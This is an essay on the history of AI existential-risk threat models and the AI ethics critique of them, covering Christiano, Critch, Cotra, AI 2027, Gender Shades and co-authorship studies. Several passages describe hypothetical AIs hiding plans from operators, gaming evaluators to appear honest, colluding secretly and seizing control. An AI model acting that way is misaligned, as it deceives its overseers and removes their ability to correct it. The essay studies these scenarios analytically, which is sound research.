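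Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system with 95% of the final design might have less than 10% of the final system's effect. For example, there may be only a small technical difference between an AI that waits because it can hide most of its plans from its operators and one that may act because it can hide all of them. He also doubted that regulators and firms would adopt the weaker systems fast enough to affect world output. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

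Professional training does not predict who took which side. Christiano was not an economist, but he came close to Hanson's position and measured takeoff the way an economist would. In the same round of discussions, he put the chance of a slow takeoff at 70%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who had trained in philosophy, gave the same probability to a fast one.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) also argued from historical cases that one project could come to dominate even if the takeoff was gradual. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold, a project that is one year ahead has the equivalent of a century's lead. The argument's weak point is that everything else might speed up too, including spying, copying and the movement of staff between firms. Staying a year ahead would then be as hard as staying a century ahead is now.

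### Getting what people measure

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano mainly disputed how fast events would unfold. A year later, in *What failure looks like*, he described what might go wrong once AI had spread widely, and he based the mechanism on how developers train systems.

A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. Machine learning is powerful for raising or lowering any number that people can measure quickly, but much less helpful with aims they cannot measure. Companies would use it to increase profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would use it to make people feel safe, partly by hiding their own failures. For a while, people would notice these problems and correct the measures, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to follow. Investors would still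 be getting richer on paper, and any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The second half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence, which training might also produce. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence will score well because a newcomer gains influence by doing a good job. If overseers then favour systems that seem honest, they also favour those best at seeming honest. Such systems would behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or after a major cyberattack. A few would then stop cooperating, the disruption would push others outside the conditions they were trained for, and people would permanently lose control.

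Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the older scenario he was criticising, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson in 2008, complained that Christiano's writing led readers to think no robot armies were involved. If AI runs the armed forces, losing control of AI means losing control of them too.

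### Services, incentives and automated firms

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler doubted that superintelligence would take the form of an agent. Drexler was an engineer in his sixties, and Bostrom's institute published the report. He started from what AI companies sell, mostly services such as translation or image recognition. AI research also consists of separate tasks, such as proposing a design, testing it and comparing results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI. This is still recursive self-improvement, but it happens across a whole industry's research and development and doesn't require any single system to rewrite itself.

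Drexler's standard example was a translation system. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then stop. It would have no plans that its operators could disrupt by switching it off. He thought researchers had pictured superintelligence as a goal-maximising agent because the idea of such an agent began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggested that engineers should start with the behaviour people want and ask how to build it, instead of imagining a complex system and asking how it will behave.

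Drexler still saw plenty of danger. Criminals could buy the same services as everyone else, companies could make harmful products that people welcomed, and linked services might start to behave like an agent. Someone might also deliberately build an agent with an open-ended goal such as making money. However, he thought competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, whereas most later systemic threat models assume people will do so. Companies have since sold general-purpose agents, which he had expected to add little. In 2023 he judged that his abstract model fitted events quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

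The systemic threat model that owes most to another discipline came from two political scientists, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe had studied why democracies seldom fight one another and how concern for reputation leads states into war. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they objected to the usual division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse because both categories focus on the last person or machine in a chain of events. They added "structural" risk, in which technology changes incentives so that careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

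Their historical example was the European railways before 1914. Timetables depended on one another, so a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might do something similar if it helped one country find another's hidden missile submarines. A government that feared losing its missiles would have a reason to fire first, and any war that followed might not involve AI.

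Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used a recent accident to show that structure matters in cases that seem purely technical. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for more social scientists and historians in AI policy, because many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody intended.

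The idea of structural risk took some time to become established. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later guide that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explained it again for people who still classified every danger as either accident or misuse.

In 2021 Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* described how such a structure could end in extinction, using several versions of a story about a "production web". Critch, a mathematician, was a central member of the older community. He had been a research fellow at MIRI and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, and had also traded shares by algorithm at Jane Street.

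The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software becomes good enough to direct staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and energy trade more and more with one another because people are too slow to deal with, and they replace their remaining workers on generous terms. Banks are also too slow, so the firms switch to their own digital currencies, and regulators lose the records needed for an audit. Courts can do little, since American competition law focuses on harm to consumers and goods have never been cheaper. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are not serving humanity, people depend on them for food and power. The firms keep producing and gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

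Critch then changed the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Correcting one AI or closing one company might change as little as distracting one walker. He wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safe.

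Critics quickly noticed a gap in the story. A firm whose AI served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as the others, and spend its profits on keeping those shareholders alive. Competition explains why firms automate, but not why none of the wealth goes to protecting people. Critch's firms have objectives that nobody fully understands, left over from the way their software was trained, so part of the alignment problem remains in his systemic story.

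### What safety researchers believed in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) measured support for the threat models that were competing by then. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers worked independently or at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

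| What caused the catastrophe | Average share of the probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence") | 16% |
| Many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, failed together | 16% |
| AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

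The medians were even closer together, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual answers were less even. Nearly all the researchers (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more. The researchers were also not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6.

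The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that this may not mean respondents had begun to doubt a fast takeoff, since they may have come to think that other disasters would happen first. The scenario's share of the total risk can also fall because other scenarios seem more likely than before. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 9% chance that a lone superintelligence will end humanity and a 1% chance that AI will do so in some other way. The first scenario accounts for 90% of the risk. If the researcher then reads Christiano and Critch and raises the second figure to 9%, the first scenario's share falls to 50%, even though its estimated probability is still 9%. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, so many respondents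 probably revised their estimates in a similar way.

Their replies can also be compared by profession. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reported that people tended slightly to worry about problems from their own field. Those in government and policy work gave more weight to war and misuse, and those in technical work gave more to AIs with the wrong goals. He read the difference off graphs as around 10% against 15%. For "Superintelligence", the average respondent was 13 points from the mean. Profession therefore seems to have mattered, but people within each profession must also have disagreed a good deal.

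Sixty people did not reply to the survey, and no one outside the field could answer it. The war scenario could overlap with the others, and at least one respondent was unsure which catastrophes to count. Clarke and colleagues also regretted calling one scenario "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book describes many. The survey is good evidence that the community no longer had one shared picture, but much weaker evidence about what a differently composed community would have thought.

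### Seventeen interviews

Transformer's complaint that AI safety is insular drew on interviews that also covered threat models. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a public subject. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Four thought a "hard takeoff", lasting months or less, was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because not every interview covered every topic. McLean chose people partly for the variety of their opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, so these figures cannot show how common each view was.

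Alex Turner had proved some of the best-known mathematical results on why AI agents might seek power, yet he was one of the two who rejected the takeover story. He explained that he had expected AI might follow the letter of a request and miss its intent, but when he asked a language model for a small program in a few words, he usually got what he meant. He still thought an AI might kill a great many people if a government told it to.

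Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of extreme and permanent inequality at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, feared that people would stop trusting banks and courts once unreliable AI was running them, much as depositors desert a failing bank. David Krueger, another machine-learning researcher, thought the underlying problem was that humanity cannot coordinate, as with climate change. But he expected that failure to end in an out-of-control system rather like the conventional superintelligence, and thought it very plausible that the last stage would take less than a month.

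Hadfield's scenario is what one might expect from someone who studies legal institutions. But Turner, Belrose and Krueger had similar technical training and came to three different conclusions. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, gave a reason to be cautious about learning from current systems. He said that a few years earlier many people had expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because that was the breakthrough people were excited about, and that they now expected it to resemble a language model.

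### The case for rapid takeover returns

While the alternatives multiplied, other researchers rebuilt the takeover scenario around modern training. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by alignment researchers at DeepMind, compares several attempts. In one, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a company trains a single model on many tasks using human feedback. The model learns that it is being trained and how its evaluators think. It behaves well because that earns the highest score, whatever its goals are. The company then sets many copies to work on research. Once people can no longer supervise them, the copies have both a motive and an opportunity to take control, without any program having to rewrite itself in isolation.

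The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims and multiplied his probabilities for them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He thought this slightly too low because disaster could also happen in scenarios where one of his assumptions was false. The DeepMind review is fairly critical of the whole literature. It describes the evidence for power-seeking in real systems as limited at that time, and raises the question of why governments in Christiano's story would not keep people in charge of military decisions.

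Two works in 2025 brought rapid takeover back to a wide audience. One was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander and three colleagues after resigning from OpenAI. In their story, an American company uses AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system that is better at research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. Officials know that the system may be misaligned, but China is only a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the officials press on, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal, and in 2030 the AIs kill everyone with biological weapons. The takeoff is fast, but nobody stops it because of the kind of competitive pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

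*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former software engineer who runs MIRI, stays closer to the original scenario. It starts from the premise that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result. Yudkowsky had a very different expectation in 2008, when he thought AI would come from a few deep insights into how minds work. The book draws an analogy with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. In the same way, they argue, an AI trained to be helpful may end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness during training, and once it is much more capable than people, it will pursue that aim at their expense.

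*Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year, presents the fullest systemic threat model. Its lead author, Jan Kulveit, trained as a physicist and runs a research group in Prague. His co-authors include Krueger and David Duvenaud, both machine-learning professors in Canada. Unlike Critch's scenario, theirs includes culture and the state as well as firms, and does not require any AI to have the wrong goals. People could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because each owner has reasons to ask an AI rather than a person. This narrows the gap in Critch's story but does not close it, because owners who saw the danger coming could still ask their AIs to help prevent it.

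Kasirzadeh, who distinguished decisive from accumulative risk in the same period, holds doctorates in mathematics and philosophy. So training in either field does not reliably lead people to favor scenarios with a single decisive event, even though Bostrom and Good did.

### The pace of change by late 2026

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI greatly accelerating AI research, while the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not. Heavy use of AI in research need not cause a fast takeoff. By Bostrom's equation, if AI adds a great deal of effort while improvements become harder to find, progress can depend heavily on AI and still continue at the same pace. A steady pace would not rule out a later takeoff, because in *AI 2027* the greatest acceleration comes once people no longer slow the research.

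Christiano's own test remains undecided because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. Output has kept growing at roughly its usual rate while AI has become far more capable. Yudkowsky had predicted that capable systems would barely affect economic growth, but anyone who expects AI to spread slowly would have predicted the same.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the second view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. All three are computer scientists, but their view is closer to the political scientists' than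 to Yudkowsky's.

As of December 2026, neither kind of threat model has displaced the other. Serious researchers defend both, and *AI 2027* combines parts of each.

### Discipline, evidence or new members

The ages, sex ratio and locations of people in the field changed too little to explain why its threat models multiplied so quickly. The mix of professions did change, as engineers who trained AI systems joined in large numbers and political scientists came to work on governance.

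The arrival of new members is a good explanation for the concept of structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought from their own discipline. They had help from the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, so the institutions that had spread the superintelligence scenario also supported one of its main rivals. But turnover does not explain the scenarios of Christiano and Critch, who had been part of the older community for years. It also cannot account for the 69% of survey respondents who had lowered their own estimates, since each of them was comparing present views with past ones.

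People can also borrow another discipline's ideas without changing profession. Critch drew on sociologists who explain behaviour by the setting people act in, and thanked Thomas Krendl Gilbert for interdisciplinary advice. He also cited *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's study of disasters in tightly connected systems, and counted Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, among the useful earlier work. Yet Yudkowsky, who had thought hard about failing institutions, still feared a single AI more. The tools of social science seem to have made systemic threat models easier to construct, but people who had those tools did not necessarily find the models more convincing.

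The shift that went furthest was in the kind of AI people wrote about, and evidence from real systems best explains it. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a program that understood and rewrote its own code. By 2025 nearly everyone who wrote about the danger, Yudkowsky included, was writing about systems that their makers train but cannot fully explain. People on both sides of the argument made that change, as one would expect if the technology was responsible. Christiano's first essay and Drexler's report both appeared before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, so the change came from machine learning in general and not from chatbots. The same evidence did much less to settle whether the danger would come from one AI or many, or how fast events would move. Turner and Yudkowsky could both study language models and draw opposite conclusions.

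Most of the field's members had come to the subject through computing or through the older community's books and forums. Because that background stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain the turn to newer scenarios, but it might help explain which ideas persisted. In 2020, despite the newer scenarios, the median researcher still assigned half of the danger to misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. Many researchers stopped assuming that there would be only one such system, but they were slower to stop seeing the AI itself as the main danger.

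## AI ethics researchers and the charge that existential risk reflects who worries about it

Political scientists brought the study of institutions into AI safety around 2019. By then, researchers in the field usually called AI ethics had spent years examining what happens when employers, police forces and courts let software make decisions. Their field also produced the bluntest demographic explanation for the fear of superintelligence, which is that affluent white men worry about it because they have little else to fear from AI.

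### Who founded the field and what they studied

The field took shape at workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which began in 2014, and held its first full conference in New York in February 2018. Nobody seems to have surveyed the early members as Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers, so the exact shares of women and of Black researchers are unknown. Author lists give a rough idea. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, co-wrote the *AI Now Report* of 2016 and a paper for that year's workshop. Women were four of the report's six authors and three of the paper's five. Two lists that both include Crawford are weak evidence, but both have a much larger share of women than a LessWrong survey in which nine in ten respondents were men.

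Black women wrote some of the field's best-known work. Safiya Noble studied search engines, Ruha Benjamin wrote about race and technology, and Joy Buolamwini tested face-analysis software. Timnit Gebru co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, and later set up DAIR, a research institute independent of large technology companies.

The field also drew on more disciplines than the early AI risk groups did. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro describe how it brought computer scientists together with social scientists and humanities scholars. Bristow and colleagues trace the field to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Lawyers had an obvious role, since much of the work concerns whether a decision was discriminatory and who should answer for it.

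*Race and Gender* (Gebru, 2019) gives typical examples of the harms. Amazon abandoned a hiring program that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". In Oakland, California, people in different neighbourhoods used drugs at roughly similar rates, but police records of drug use came mostly from Black neighbourhoods. A program trained on such records sends extra police to those neighbourhoods. They make extra arrests, which become new training data and seem to confirm the program's predictions.

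The policing example has the structure of a systemic threat model. The software works as its makers intended, a police force follows it, and each round reinforces the next. The harm differs in scale, since it falls on particular neighbourhoods and does not threaten humanity's future.

### The Gender Shades audit

As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini found that face-detection software did not register her until she put on a white mask, as she recalled in a New York Times article, *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (2018). She and Gebru then tested three companies' programs for labelling a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) describes weaknesses in how earlier tests compared ethnic groups. A 2015 US government test used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study sorted people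 into "Caucasian" and everyone else, and concluded that ethnicity made no difference.

The standard photo collections had a similar gap. The US government had designed one of them to be geographically diverse, yet only 4.4% of the 500 people in it were women with darker skin. A program could have misclassified all 22 and still classified more than 95% of the people correctly.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and most people there have either much darker or much lighter skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

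| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A company that reported only its overall accuracy could have advertised about 90%. Breaking down results by gender and by skin tone, but not by both together, would have revealed a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker people, about half or slightly more of its rate for darker women.

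Poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis using only South Africa, where the portraits were consistently good. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other groups.

Gebru later wrote that their own lives and their reading on intersectionality had led them to look at skin type and gender together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term, often explains it with a 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired both women and Black people. But it hired women as secretaries, a job it did not give to Black people, and it hired men for its factories, so looking at sex and race separately hid the exclusion of Black women.

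This is a good example of what standpoint theory predicts. Experience suggested the comparison, and measurement then convinced people who had never had trouble with a camera. Some kinds of bias could be noticed without that experience, since researchers had reported in 2012 that face recognition of the type American police used was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Experience also did not reveal the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin went along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) noted that most of the misclassified darker women had short hair, and tested whether hair was responsible.

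Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had substantially reduced the gaps. No comparable test exists for the claim that a superintelligence would seize power, so error rates cannot reveal whether the background of the people making that claim has given them a blind spot.

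### Critics on why people fear superintelligence

Crawford made the demographic argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a June 2016 New York Times article. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries.

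That is a claim about motive, and Crawford hedged it with "perhaps". She also claimed that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the sexism and racism already built into AI. She did not argue that superintelligence was impossible or would be harmless. In October 2016, she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in the Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems in use. Whether those fears are a distraction does not depend on who holds them.

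Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, AI safety grew from 34 papers a year to 1,282. AI ethics grew from 318 to 1,213 and remained between 5% and 7% of all papers. So safety research did not shrink ethics research overall, although by 2025 ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. Paper counts are also a poor measure of grants and politicians' attention, where critics think the distraction is worst.

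Crawford's remark is an incomplete explanation. Wealth and whiteness may protect people from biased software, which would leave them free to worry about something larger. But that does not explain why they would focus on superintelligence rather than nuclear war or engineered plagues, which also threaten the rich.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. He found it telling that few people predicting disaster imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. He repeated the point in a later essay.

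Pinker has a separate argument about whether the fear is justified. In a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he says that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom also accept. They still expect trouble because they think power would be useful for almost any goal. Alignment Forum readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had been debating the subject for years without addressing this step. Someone may reasonably doubt it, but male psychology has no bearing on it, because the standard argument does not assume that the machine loves power.

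The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explained the fear of AI in terms of business rather than sex. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and turns the whole Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved like this, pursuing growth regardless of the harm to everyone else. In a line that Salon (2017) quoted, he wrote that their owners had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

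Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves nothing about the future. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build them. According to a University of Notre Dame summary, Chiang later argued in the New Yorker that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. That argument does not depend on the moral character of California's billionaires.

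Chiang's explanation of why people fear superintelligence fits Musk better than it fits the people he got the idea from. Yudkowsky had no company to run when he began to fear superintelligence, and Norbert Wiener was warning a trade union about automated factories. Yet if Chiang is right about companies, his observation supports a systemic threat model, because firms that ignore everything except growth would be dangerous owners of powerful AI. Andrew Critch later based his "production web" story on much the same idea.

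The broadest critique is by Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist community before turning against it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to British and American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.)

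Torres traced transhumanism back to eugenics in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some hoped eventually to move beyond humanity altogether. Transhumanists took up that hope when genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI seemed to offer quicker ways to fulfil it. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survived with the hope, and that people building AGI talk about "safety" to avoid being held to account. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. Drexler, who would count as a transhumanist in their history, also preferred task-specific services to a single general agent.

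Their argument mainly targets the wish to build AGI and explains much less about the fear of it. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the movement contains both accelerationists and "doomers", who want the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If one tradition produces both, belonging to it cannot explain which view someone holds. The Extropians already suggested this. Bristow and colleagues report the further objections that the acronym combines distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative.

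One part of the critique bears on whether the scenario is true. In Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement took over the eugenicists' conception of IQ and intelligence. Bostrom's takeoff equation does treat intelligence as one number that can keep rising. If no such quantity exists, it is unclear what the equation describes. But to take over, an AI would need to be very good at things like planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, rather than score high on a single scale, and researchers can test each of those abilities separately.

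### People who do not fit the profile

Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, and Yoshua Bengio, then 59, began warning publicly about loss of control in 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Neither had belonged to the early AI risk groups, and both knew far more about machine learning than most early readers of LessWrong. Their concern is strong evidence that people who are neither young nor outsiders to AI research can find the scenario persuasive.

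It is weaker evidence against Crawford, since both are white men with successful careers. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton in 2023 about the harms Gebru had described, he said that machines replacing humans as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote his answer as an example of the attitude they oppose. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award and has a similar background, thinks fears of AI takeover are badly exaggerated, so being an eminent white man in machine learning does not determine whether someone holds Hinton's view.

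Women have also led parts of AI safety. Ajeya Cotra wrote one of the most detailed modern accounts of how an AI takeover could happen. Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, and Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Their work shows that concern about existential risk does not depend on a male outlook, but these examples are too few to establish whether men are more likely to share it.

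In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. It attracted more than 30,000 signatures. Concern had spread well beyond the original community. AI ethics researchers objected strongly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a later statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference".

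The critics also share a background, as most of those best known in AI safety circles studied or worked at elite American universities and large technology companies. They are hardly a unified group, though. Pinker and Chiang are men, and Gebru has criticised Pinker for linking ancestry to intelligence. Researchers in Africa and India have raised priorities that American AI ethics often neglected. Within AI ethics, Silva and Oduro found that only 77 of 4,226 papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in their abstracts.

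If a comfortable life leads some people to overrate the risk of superintelligence, experience of discrimination could lead others to overrate bias. Women researchers do tend to worry about bias more than men do. Background may explain what each side attends to, but it doesn't make their evidence equal. Anyone can rerun the Gender Shades test, while nobody can run repeated trials of an existential catastrophe. That makes bias easier to measure, but not necessarily the larger harm.

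### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove off-topic papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and labelled authors by their papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

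About 83% of the collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller tested whether this could be chance by randomly shuffling the category labels on the same network, and a separation that large almost never appeared.

They also counted the steps from one researcher to another through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. That is about a fifth fewer connections than one would expect if the labels made no difference. The fields still overlap, though, and just over half of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

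The people who connect AI safety and AI ethics research mostly have many co-authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a fragile elite. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among authors, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a single field from 83% to 91%. Roytburg and Miller did not record the authors' sex, race or training, so their results cannot show whether people with unusual backgrounds are more likely to cross between the fields.

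Their "safety" category is also much wider than the community that worried about superintelligence. It includes general work on making AI systems robust and explainable, as Silva and Oduro point out. Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition and still found few papers on the classic fears. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave. Only 28 dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. (Many authors of the other papers may have had a takeover in mind, and much of the writing on threat models appears on forums and company websites that neither study covered.)

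### Whether the gap kept institutions out of AI safety

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think the boundary between the fields matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they propose that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. They complain that the field has treated work on privacy, damage to democracy and the private concentration of power as marginal. Concentrated power and weakened democracy are important parts of most systemic threat models, so their marginal treatment is some evidence that the boundary kept useful work out.

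The two fields also rely on different evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 4.8% of ethics papers used evidence from systems in real use and 4.9% used audits, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% of safety papers. Researchers can learn how a model fails by testing it in a laboratory, but they have to study a police department to learn whether it ignores those failures.

The boundary has also affected policy. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, a bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs. Most leading AI companies have taken the narrower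 view. According to Silva and Oduro, their safety frameworks typically set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

Even so, separate networks were probably not the main reason that systemic threat models arrived late. Bostrom described one in 2002, long before AI ethics had a conference. Zwetsloot, Dafoe, Christiano and Critch later developed such models in and around AI safety, drawing on political science, economics and sociology, without much help from AI ethics. AI ethics also didn't have many ready-made institutional theories to offer. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 65% of ethics papers were mainly about fairness or privacy, and about 4% mainly about governance and law.

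The gap may be as much a result of the disagreement as a cause of it. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers generally think a rogue AI is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. People who believe that have little reason to write papers about how institutions might lose control of one. Co-authorship data from 2020 onwards cannot show whether the gap or the disagreement came first.

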